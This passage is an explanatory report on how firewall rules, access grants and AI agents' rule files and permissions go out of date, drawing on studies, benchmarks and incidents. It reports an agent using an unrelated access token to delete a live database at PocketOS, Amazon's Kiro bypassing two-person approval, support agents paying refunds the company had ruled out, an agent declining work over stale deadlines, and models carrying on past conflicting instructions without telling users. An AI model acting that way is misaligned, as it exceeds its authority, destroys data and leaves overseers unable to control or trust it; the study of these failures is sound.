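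A single fault in a group can also have large effects. After a server in Boston restarted, a drug classification service began returning an empty group for drugs that prevent blood clots. An alert then recommended such a drug for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one, and fired about 70,000 more times than expected in 19 days. Users complained almost immediately, but staff took several weeks to find and fix the cause. At another hospital, someone corrected a group of heart-disease codes to fix one alert and broke another alert that used the same group.

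Access permissions for groups carry the same risk. Someone who joins a group gains its access without any change to the permissions, so reviewers need to check the membership list as well.

The 2022 study recommends that designers of drug groups specify how a drug is taken, even if it currently comes in only one form, so that a future nasal spray is not added to a group meant for tablets. It also recommends that the software notify staff when an existing drug becomes available in a new form, so they can check its groups before the alerts become inaccurate.

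## How do the instructions and permissions of AI agents go out of date?

An AI agent works under written instructions, code checks that can block its actions, and credentials that let it into other systems. All three can go out of date in the same ways as firewall rules, but an agent's instructions can also go out of date when a company replaces its language model. An instruction written to prevent the old model's mistakes may no longer be needed.

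| Kind of rule | Example | Change that makes it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | "The tests are in this folder" | Someone moves the tests |
| Written instruction | "Don't use em dashes in letters" | A new model doesn't use them anyway |
| Code check | Block one command that deletes files | The agent gets a new tool that also deletes files |
| Credential | A key to the order database | The agent's task ends |

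### Instructions that name missing files

Rule files often name files, commands and functions in their project, and these references can break as the project changes. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for broken references in 612 rule files from 356 public projects, using a program written to check ordinary documentation. The program took the names in each current rule file, kept those that had existed in the project's code when the file was created, and searched for them in the current code.

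Of the 18,048 names in the projects' rule files, 230 (1.3%) had disappeared. Even this low rate affected 82 projects (23.0%), because a project's rule files contained about 50 names on average. Most of the affected projects had only one or two missing names.

The 23.0% figure is rough. When one of the researchers checked 50 of the missing names by hand, 32 were broken references, 12 were false alarms and six were unclear. The program could also miss outdated instructions. It ignored any name that entered the code after the rule file was created, and it couldn't detect an outdated instruction that names nothing in the code, such as a convention the team has dropped.

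Editing a rule file doesn't necessarily fix its outdated lines. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, traced three such lines in active projects. One was a command for running a group of tests in pyflow, a program that analyzes code. The tests moved to another folder on July 14, 2026, and the maintainers then edited the rule file twice without correcting the command. The outdated lines in the other two projects remained after 13 and 4 edits to their rule files. The researchers were looking for lines that were still wrong, so these cases don't show how long outdated lines usually last. No agent edited a rule file in 732 test runs on bugs in these projects, but none had been asked to.

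### Common faults in rule files

In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) looked for what else goes wrong with rule files. They drew up a list of six faults from 14 articles of advice on writing the files, then examined the rule files of 100 popular projects. They used a language model to search for four of the faults, and one of the researchers checked each result. They found the other two just by counting lines or edits.

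| Fault | Files out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Repeats style rules that other software already enforces | 58 |
| Has at least 200 lines | 42 |
| Includes instructions that only rare tasks need | 29 |
| Has not changed since it was created | 24 |
| Contains contradictory instructions | 16 |
| Mentions another document without explaining its purpose | 14 |

The paper's abstract gives 62% for the first fault, but that includes four cases that the manual check rejected.

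Only the fourth fault is directly about age. All 24 projects with an unedited rule file kept changing, two of them more than 1,500 times. Dos Santos and colleagues didn't compare these files with the current code, so some may still be right, especially if they contain only general advice.

Contradictions can also appear as a file ages. One file had an instruction to put new components in one folder and, further down, an instruction to create them in another. This could happen if a team moved the folder and corrected only one instruction, but the researchers don't report how the contradiction arose. Of the 16 files with contradictions, 13 had at least 200 lines, perhaps because a long file has more pairs of instructions that could conflict.

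Colleagues rarely discuss changes to these files. The researchers found 383 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review) involving the 100 rule files, and only 17 contained a substantive discussion of the file between people.

### Why developers edit their rules

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 83 public projects whose developers used one of five AI programming tools. The projects had 325 rule files containing 7,310 rules. Developers had changed 117 of the files by October 2025. The researchers examined 1,540 changes to individual rules. Additions were the most common type of change in most categories, and 296 of the changes (19%) were deletions.

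Rules that describe the project changed most often. There were 39 changes for every 100 rules on business logic and 37 for every 100 on folder structure, but only 7 for every 100 on security. Security rules may need fewer updates, or developers may neglect them.

For 511 of the changes, the researchers could identify a reason from the developer's description or from other files that changed at the same time.

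| Reason for the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cover new parts of the project or new features of the tool | 150 | 29% |
| Give the AI more background | 134 | 26% |
| Keep up with changes in the project | 96 | 19% |
| Make the wording clearer | 90 | 18% |
| Correct the AI's mistakes | 32 | 6% |
| Remove obsolete or redundant rules | 9 | 2% |

About a fifth of the explained changes therefore repaired rules that the project had outgrown. The last row covers rules that developers dropped because models had improved, along with other unneeded rules. It probably undercounts these removals, because the researchers could explain only 9% of all deletions (26 in the table), compared with 39% of additions and modifications. Developers may have removed many more obsolete rules without saying why.

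In a survey by the same researchers, 78% of 99 developers said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors, far more than the 6% in the table. The two figures measure different things, because developers could choose several reasons and project records often omit the error behind a change. In the survey, 48% also said they added rules when the AI made mistakes. If these answers are accurate, many rules exist because of something a particular model once did, and the files may not record which model or what it did.

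### Six weeks with one set of rules

The most detailed record of how such rules age comes from a single user. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) follows one rule set from September 4 to October 15, 2026. The rules governed a private collection of text files and small programs for job applications, language study and personal deadlines, which three AI agents edited daily. The agents shared a main rule file, instruction files for particular tasks, and code checks that could block a command or reject a change.

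The user's policy was to add a rule or check after any mistake that might recur, and to log the reason. Agents needed permission to edit a rule, and nothing prompted anyone to remove one.

The log and other records showed 118 failures. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi counted a failure as recurring if another of the same kind followed the fix, and as not recurring if none did for at least seven days.

| Kind of failure | Number | Recurred | Did not recur | Unknown |
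|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Fault in the agent program or its provider | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Problem with synchronizing files | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk to secrets or privacy | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 16 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Stale documentation means statements that were no longer true, such as the name of a retired program. Not all of them were rules, but agents read and relied on them.

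Of the 48 cases of stale documentation, 35 came from a single day, October 14, when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had language models check the whole collection twice. Without those 35, stale documentation would make up 13 of 83 failures (16%), fewer than the 20 wrong facts. Nobody ran a comparable search for the other kinds of failure, so a thorough one might have found more of them too.

In the 13 earlier cases, each check stopped one kind of error, but a different kind turned up within nine days. On September 24, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that have to change together. Outdated counts of files then appeared in the documents, and new checks on October 3 dealt with those. References to retired programs appeared next and needed another fix on October 9.

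### Cutting the rules by a third

The rule text also grew quickly. The main rule file went from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set a limit on its length. By the end of the study, the file was down to 1,435 words, but much of the text had moved into the instruction files for particular tasks. The total rose from 4,921 words to 17,366 by day 18.

On day 20, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi merged repeated rules and shortened explanations, which cut the total by 32% to 11,877 words. It then grew by about 155 words a day and reached 15,122 by day 41. At that pace, it would have returned to its previous length in another two weeks. Chakrabarti saw similar regrowth after rewrites in his study of 1,867 projects.

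Some of the new text may have been necessary, since the collection was new and growing. At least part of it came from the failures, 23 of which led to a new or revised written rule. Another 38 led to a change in software, and the other 57 needed only a correction to the affected document.

### Can a language model find what is out of date?

The system included a monthly audit, in which a language model compared the documentation with the current files and their history. To test the audit, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi copied the collection as it stood just before the October 14 corrections. The copy contained 47 statements that those corrections fixed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also planted 20 new errors in the copy, then ran the audit three times with each of three models.

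| Model | Share of 47 real stale statements found | Share of 20 planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

The figures are averages per run. Opus had Haiku helpers read the files, which may be why it found fewer real errors than Sonnet did. There were only eight false alarms across all nine runs.

Repeating the audit helped somewhat. Sonnet's three runs together found 30 of the 47 statements (64%), but all nine runs missed the same 12. The models did best when another current file contradicted the stale statement, finding 30 of 37 such cases in at least one run. When only the files' history revealed the error, they found two of five. Among the planted errors, they caught every wrong schedule but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a program did.

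Planted errors therefore made the audit look better than it was. Even the figures for real errors may be too high, because an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47, so the test favors errors such models can detect. Such an audit also can't detect a change that nobody has recorded in the files, such as the invented company's promise to its customer.

### Does a new model still need the old rules?

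Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested five old fixes by recreating the situations that had led to them. For each fix, the researcher made two copies of the collection as it stood beforehand and added only the fix to one of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy, for 30 runs in all.

| Past failure | Type of fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
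| Left old counts in documents after adding an instruction file | Code check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used an em dash in a cover letter | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ran a command that wiped unsaved notes | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Estimated at least twice the time a task really took | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

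The outdated counts were the only problem that returned without the fix. When the check was active, it rejected the agent's first attempt and listed the wrong numbers, which the agent then corrected. Even this result could be chance, since it would have a 10% probability if the check made no difference.

The other rows are weaker evidence that the fixes had become unnecessary. The third test doesn't show whether the model would avoid em dashes unprompted, because a written ban on them was in force in both copies. In the fourth, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the check had nothing to block. The fifth produced no result because the agent declined all six runs. A separate rule required it to put off inessential work when a deadline was near, and the copies contained old deadlines that looked close on the computer's clock.

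Only the second row, then, tests whether a written rule was still needed. The agent looked up the latest decision every time, with or without the rule. But three runs are too few to show that it no longer makes the old mistake. An agent that still made the mistake half the time would get through three runs without an error one time in eight.

The original failures also involved different models, including Claude Opus, so the improvement may not come from Sonnet 5.5 being newer. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated two of the tests on other models to see whether a model's age mattered. Two older Sonnet models used an em dash in two of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used none in 12. A difference that small could easily be chance.

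Sonnet 4.5, one of the older models, overestimated how long a task would take in two of three runs without the rule on estimates and two of three with it. A rule like that may never have worked, in which case it isn't outdated.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model prompted each rule and testing the rule again after an upgrade. Retesting can be cheap, as the 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Checking for rare mistakes takes more runs. To be 95% sure that an agent makes a mistake less than once in 100 attempts would take about 300 runs without an error, which would cost about $35 at the same rate. When several agents share a rule file, as they did here, a rule that one model no longer needs may still help another.

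All of this evidence comes from one person's collection, and the same person designed the rules, chose the tests and settled disputed classifications. The study shows how rules can outlive their purpose, but it doesn't show how many rules elsewhere have done so.

### How code checks age

Some code checks stay accurate as things change. For example, when someone adds an instruction file, a document that gives the number of such files becomes wrong, but a check that compares that number with the actual files still works.

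Other checks look for a fixed pattern of text. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's checks was meant to block the command that had wiped the notes, but the check missed it if the agent put certain options before the command. The same check blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command. These faults were there from the start, but a fixed pattern can also go out of date when a new tool offers another way to do the same thing.

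A fix can also cause new problems. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set up a program that regularly fetched the latest versions of files so that agents wouldn't edit old copies. The program sometimes ran while an agent was working, which caused conflicts between files until another check paused it during agent sessions.

### Permissions that last too long

An AI agent's credentials can outlast their purpose, just as an employee's access can. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and chatbots into 12 kinds of failure. One kind, "overextension of delegated authority", covers permissions that remain after the conditions for them have changed, or that spread to new activities. It was found in 44 incidents. The agent was acting largely on its own in 28 of these, and a person was involved at each step in the other 16.

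In one case, Microsoft's Copilot assistant could still show saved copies of more than 20,000 GitHub projects after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because withdrawing public access to the originals did not affect the copies. Some of the projects contained access keys.

In December 2025, Amazon's programming agent, Kiro, received an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. Two people normally had to approve a change to a live system, but this access let Kiro skip that step. It deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. This looks more like a gap than a leftover grant, because the engineer may still have needed the access. The permission suited an engineer but became too broad when an agent could use it too.

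These counts don't show how common such failures are, because Wang and colleagues relied on two public databases, which are likely to miss failures that companies catch internally or never notice. The incidents with more independent agents are mostly recent, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the difference between 28 and 16.

An agent can also keep its access after people stop using it. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks and found that about 76% of the agents that were switched on hadn't run for 60 days, and 44% hadn't run for 180 days (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*). Outsiders could start about a quarter of the inactive agents by sending a message to a web address, because the agents didn't verify who had sent it. The company also found that 19% of agents had settings that contained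 keys that never expired.

Arrakis sells security services, so it benefits if companies worry about forgotten agents. Its customers may also differ from other companies. Some agents run only once a quarter, so the 60-day figure includes agents that are still needed.

### When users write the permissions

Users could set limits for an agent before it starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

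People in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. People in the third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | People | Average requests for approval | Unrequested actions blocked |
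|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model decides some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| User writes rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, only their difference from the first group remained statistically reliable. Yan added more people to the third group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

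Participants put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private data, where none of the simulated actions was necessary, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and ten chose "never". Participants didn't know in advance which actions would come up, so they may have wanted to decide case by case.

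The simulation covered a single day and had no real consequences, so it doesn't show how such rules go out of date. A "never" rule can become too strict when the user's needs change. An "ask" rule allows nothing until someone approves, so only the ten "allow" rules could leave permissions in place after they are no longer needed.

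## What does an AI agent do under an outdated rule?

A firewall applies an outdated rule exactly as written, but an AI agent can consider the purpose of a written instruction. If a rule bans shoes in a room to keep the floor clean, someone in brand-new shoes violates its wording but not its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports experiments in which people used both wording and purpose to judge such cases. In earlier studies, language models' judgments correlated very highly with people's, although the models may have seen the same cases in their training data.

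This flexibility doesn't extend to the agent's permissions, although the agent can choose whether to use them.

Suppose the invented company has an agent that answers its customers. The table compares what a simple program would do in four situations with what an agent could do at its best.

| Situation | Example | Simple program | Agent at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old ban blocks needed work | "No orders from abroad", written before the company could export | Refuses the order | Asks whether the ban still applies |
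| A leftover permission allows an unwanted act | The agent can still pay refunds to the former partner | Pays the refund | Notices that the contract has ended |
| Old and new versions conflict | One page allows returns for 30 days, a newer one for 14 | Applies the first match | Works out which page is newer |
| No rule covers the case | The company now sells gift cards but has no rule on refunding them | Applies the default | Asks a person |

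In tests and in practice, agents often fall short of the last column.

### Old bans

Language models can be more rigid than people in applying rules. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) reports that models refused almost every exception to a policy, however small. In one scenario, flour cost one cent more than the limit a friend had set. People were more willing to make exceptions, especially when the breach was slight.

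These models dated from early 2025 or before, and the friend's limit was not outdated. But an agent facing an outdated ban needs the same kind of judgment, because it has to decide whether whoever wrote the ban would still want it to refuse. Outdated facts can have a similar effect, as when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's agent declined a task because old deadlines looked close.

### A deleted database

The closest documented case of an agent misusing a leftover permission happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with a login credential. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live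 database at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the deletion caused an outage of more than 30 hours at PocketOS. The company's founder confirmed the following Monday that the data had been recovered.

It isn't clear that the token was a leftover, because none of these sources shows whether anyone still needed it. In Railway's version of events, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the token was long-lived and gave access to everything in the customer's account. That was more access than the work required, so the token was too broad from the start.

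Railway's own system had a better example of an outdated rule. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but if a program sent the same command directly, Railway deleted the volume at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had long relied on the system carrying out any authenticated command, and that the assumptions behind this design fit agents less well. After the incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to direct commands too.

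PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules, but they didn't prevent the deletion. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it "should have asked you first". Live Science cautions that a language model generates such statements from patterns in text, so this one is poor evidence of why the agent acted.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It warns that nothing in a typical agent stops it from acting on an expired permission. The survey found that research has concentrated on how agents store and retrieve information and has paid less attention to how they give it up.

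### When old and new rules conflict

If an agent receives two contradictory instructions, their order can decide which one it follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested this on 14 models that anyone can download, using 1,080 scenarios and almost 1.9 million replies. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, 23% to 63% followed the earlier one.

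Someone who adds a rule at the bottom of a rule file may therefore see no change, like an administrator who adds a line to the end of a Cisco access list. The study didn't include the commercial models behind Claude Code or Codex, which may behave differently.

An agent that searches a large store of notes may see only the old version of a rule. Many such searches rank notes by how closely they resemble the question, regardless of age. *StaleBench* (2026) gives the example of a cyclist who changed teams. Notes about his old and new teams match the question "which team does he ride for now?" about equally well. Across a set of real facts, the search ranked the outdated version first 53% of the time.

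The new rule may also exist only in practice. A team may switch to a new way of recording messages but leave the old one in its rule file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects with this kind of conflict and asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each. Each project required four or five choices. Across all projects, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the rule file and 4.2% matched the existing code.

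Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The agent program presents the rule file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less weight so that malicious text on a web page or in a file can't take control of the agent. The same training makes the model favor an outdated rule over current code.

The researchers then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%.

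This fix assumes that the rule file is the outdated source, as it was in all 40 projects. But a team may write a new rule first and update its code over the following months. The added sentence would then make agents continue the practice the team is trying to end.

An outdated rule can be worse than none. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohammadi and others in which agents chose the preferred way to write code 100% of the time when the written standard called for it, 33% of the time with no standard, and never when the standard called for a worse way.

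### Instructions that cause an error

Agents cope better when an outdated instruction produces an error. Mehtiyev and colleagues asked agents to fix bugs under three versions of a rule file, with an outdated line left in, corrected or removed. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version they had.

The agents still used the outdated line when a task called for it. When pyflow's rule file contained the old test command, they ran it in 78 of 80 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected command, an increase of a third. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the repair ran no tests because the folder in the command no longer existed, but the way the agent had written the command made the computer report success.

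Deleting the line didn't save Sonnet any effort in this case, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. Correcting the line removed the wasted work.

### A company whose policies keep changing

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how agents cope with changing rules. It contains 668 customer-support tickets, most of them for an invented airline and an invented AI provider. One language model, the builder, reads the company's documents and internal chats and writes a support agent. The company's policies then change over six stages, and the builder has to update the agent each time without a list of the changes.

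The support agent handles each ticket in a conversation with a simulated customer. A program then checks the outcome, including whether the agent paid the right refund and sent the ticket to the right team. The agent has to pass every check. The researchers ran 15,571 conversations with agents from seven builders.

The airline had more than 10,000 documents, far too many for the agent to read at once. Six builders each tried six methods of giving the agent access to the policies. In two of the methods, the agent searched the original documents with either a search index or simple commands for finding and opening files. In the other four, the builder first rewrote the policies in a shorter, current form.

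| Source of the policies | Passed, new rule | Passed, unchanged rule | Passed, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents, search index | 47% | 41% | 34% |
| Original documents, file commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Rewritten notes, search index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Rewritten notes, file commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Rewritten policies in the agent's prompts | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Network of linked facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |

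Agents given the original documents scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower on changed rules than on new ones. Devanathan and colleagues report a gap of 3 to 7 points for agents given rewritten policies, although the rounded figures in the table give at most 6. They explain that rewriting removes the old policies, which the original documents keep alongside their replacements.

All six designs faced the same tickets, so they can be compared even if tickets about changed rules are harder than tickets about new rules. Rewriting also keeps its advantage when changed rules are compared with unchanged rules instead of new ones. Agents that used the original documents did 7 points worse on changed rules than on unchanged rules, while the other agents ranged from 5 points worse to 2 points better.

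Rewriting the policies as notes also more than halved the cost of handling each ticket. With file commands, it took roughly 80 tickets for the savings to cover the extra cost of writing and updating the notes.

### How many old versions can an agent tolerate?

A few outdated versions did little harm. On one airline ticket about a hotel refund, agents that held three or four old versions of the rules passed all 14 attempts. Agents that used file commands on the original documents kept old copies of nearly a third of their current rules, yet did almost as well overall as agents with rewritten policies in their prompts.

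The agent did much worse when it held more outdated versions of rules. Among airline tickets for which it had every rule it needed, its pass rate fell from about 70% to about a third when it held six or more outdated versions.

The old versions may not have caused the whole drop. Devanathan and colleagues recorded which versions an agent held, not which ones influenced its decision. Tickets that involve many rules can accumulate more old versions and may also be harder for other reasons.

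Missing a rule hurt agents more than keeping an outdated one, so a builder can do more damage by deleting too many rules than by deleting too few. One builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, used files' modification dates to update its agent for the AI provider. It missed dozens of newly added pages, and the agent's score dropped sharply.

In a separate test with 67 tickets and no more than 60 documents, the researchers added archived pages and drafts that contradicted current rules, and pass rates stayed about the same. The builders could read every file and discard the outdated ones; in one case, the agent compared the dates itself instead. The added pages all had a date or a label such as "draft", which outdated pages in a real company often lack.

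In most failed checks, the agent had the rule it needed but didn't ask the customer the right question or took the wrong action. Outdated rules were not the main reason for failure in any of the tests. When customers without a valid claim politely asked for an exception, about nine in ten agents paid them, even though the company had ruled out such exceptions. The models in the flour test, by contrast, refused harmless exceptions.

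The researchers ran each combination of builder and design only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, powered every support agent and simulated every customer. A different model might handle old versions better or worse, and real customers may be less predictable.

### When no rule covers the case

When Devanathan and colleagues deleted decisive clauses from two rules, builders' pass rates on the same 67 tickets fell by a median of 15 percentage points.

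One of these clauses named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Without that clause, the agent should have left the team field alone or passed the ticket to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every affected ticket. They sent the requests to a team called Eng Platform and told customers that the right team had them. The only document that named Eng Platform was a note marked as no longer applicable.

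Labels on outdated pages worked when a current rule was available, but they failed here because the note was the only answer available. A company that withdraws a policy without replacing it could have the same problem. Marking the old page as retired may not be enough, but an instruction such as "no team owns this at present, so ask a supervisor" would give the agent something current to follow.

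### Noticing that a fact no longer holds

Companies often don't announce that a rule has ended. An agent may have to infer it from other news, such as a message that a partner's contract has expired. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in *STALE*, using facts about people. In one example, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions a broken leg but says nothing about the commute.

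The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, each with three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes the old fact is still true, for instance by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third asks for help that depends on the new situation, such as a commute plan for the week.

Half of the score comes from scenarios where the news concerns the same fact, such as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half comes from scenarios like the broken leg, where the news concerns something else and the agent has to work out the consequence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall.

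| Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers | News about the same fact | News about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Question assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Asked for help that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% |

The model usually identified the old fact as wrong when asked about it directly, but it rarely flagged the error when a question assumed the fact was right. This matters for outdated rules because people seldom ask whether a rule still applies. An employee is more likely to write "process this under the partner agreement" than "do we still have a partner agreement?"

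Programs that manage an agent's memory didn't reliably help. The best existing one, LightMem, often found the new information but rarely retired the old. When new information arrived, it retrieved the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, a memory program that, when news arrives, identifies which stored facts no longer hold. It raised the score of a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain on the first two kinds of question. On requests that depended on the new fact, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43%, less than Gemini scored without CUPMEM. These results, like those for the rewritten policies in the customer-support test, suggest that sorting out old information when a change arrives is better than leaving the agent to do it later.

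Newer models may score higher, but *The Memory Trust Gap* (September 2026) still reported a best result of 55.2%. It also cites earlier research in which larger models could be more susceptible to conflicting evidence, so a larger model won't necessarily solve the problem.

### Do agents make outdated rules more dangerous?

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) argued that agents are riskier than people because they act faster and lack people's sense that a live system differs from a test copy. "A human hesitates before a bad command," the company wrote. Railway had a reason to favor this explanation, since its own system had carried out the deletion without a delay. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse.

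The argument also applies to instructions. Experienced employees often know which rules in the handbook nobody follows any more. An agent that has only the handbook lacks this information and can apply an outdated rule widely before anyone notices. In Xu and Wu's projects, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated rule file in 20 of its 80 runs without the added sentence. It removed a median of 198 lines in those 20 runs, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of them.

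Unlike a firewall, an agent can notice a contradiction in its instructions and ask about it, but it may not ask. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that language models, especially commercial ones, were good at detecting conflicting instructions. When they had to carry out such instructions, however, several went ahead without telling the user.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in five models told to play two opposing roles at once, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. The models raised the conflict in 96% of their answers when asked whether the roles were compatible, but in only half of their answers when given a task to do. All five models were small or mid-sized, and conflicts between company rules may be easier or harder to spot than conflicts between personalities.

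In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs even without the added sentence, while Codex did so in only two. But Claude Code reported it in its final reply, and by then it had usually followed the outdated rule. The runs were unattended, so nobody was there to answer a question. A late report is useful when someone will review the code before using it, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was lost in nine seconds.

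With the added sentence, both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs, so an organization can learn about such conflicts by asking agents to report them. There is therefore a reasonably strong case for agents as a safeguard against outdated instructions when the instructions contradict something else the agent can see and the agent reports the conflict before doing anything irreversible. None of these experiments compared agents with employees working under the same outdated rules, so they don't show which is safer overall.

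The worry about agents is better supported for leftover permissions, because there may be no contradiction for an agent to notice. For example, if the former partner's agent collects new orders from the invented company's database every night, rule 3 still lets it in. Unless someone tells the agent that the contract has ended, it has no reason to check whether it should stop.

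## Does periodic review find outdated rules?

In a scheduled access review, someone goes through the existing grants or firewall rules and confirms or withdraws each one. These reviews find some outdated rules, but there is little evidence on what share they find. In the one company-wide review with detailed published results, reviewers removed 1.2% of the grants, but nobody knows how many they should have removed.

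### The steps of a review

A periodic review can fail at any step: listing the rules, finding someone who can judge each one, asking that person whether the rule is still needed, removing it if it isn't, and confirming that the removal worked.

A review's list of rules may leave out whole systems. A provincial department in Alberta didn't complete effective reviews of access to 12 of its applications, and three of those had no review at all in 2023–24, according to CTV News' *3 provincial departments at risk for unauthorized access to personal information*. Even a complete list won't show that a needed rule was never written.

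Finding the right person to review a rule is hard because the knowledge needed is often spread across an organization. A technician who reviews the invented company's rule 1 will find a working machine at 10.9.0.20 and may keep the rule. An accounts manager would know that the company no longer runs its own payroll, but may not know what the address is for. Reviewers who don't understand a rule will probably keep it.

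A decision to remove access then has to reach someone who can carry it out. The Government of Canada's *Audit of employee offboarding* describes a system that automatically sent the IT branch a request to revoke access the day after an employee left. Some of these requests were still unresolved after 60 days.

Finally, a person who loses a permission may still have the same access through a group, so someone has to check what the person can still do. Looking for similar faults elsewhere also helps. FedScoop reported that after an audit found excessive privileges at US Customs and Border Protection, the agency revoked them and ran a scan that found no similar errors.

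### What the payment card standard requires

PCI DSS is the security standard for organizations that handle payment card data. Wazuh, a security software company, quotes its requirement that organizations review the configurations of network security controls, such as firewalls, at least every six months to confirm that they are "relevant and effective".

They must also review user accounts, including those of suppliers, at least every six months to ensure that access still fits each person's job, according to Microsoft's guide to the standard. The full wording, on the compliance website myctrl.tools, also requires the organization to address inappropriate access and management to acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. This requirement was optional until March 31, 2025.

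According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard, the organization decides how often to review accounts that belong to programs after analyzing the risk. The account for Nadia's forgotten spreadsheet program could therefore go more than six months without a review.

The standard is much less specific about how well people must review. Under version 4.0.1, companies that provide services to others must have someone check every three months that other staff are doing tasks such as firewall reviews (WithPCI's *12.4.2 Additional requirement for service providers only*). According to WithPCI, an assessor tests compliance with one of the access review requirements by interviewing the responsible staff and examining documents. The procedure sets no limit on how many unneeded grants reviewers may miss, and it doesn't include rechecking a sample of their approvals.

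According to an opinion article in SecurityWeek, many regulated organizations finish their reviews on time while managers "mindlessly approve access for everyone". The article includes no data, so it is only one practitioner's testimony.

### 71,464 decisions at one company

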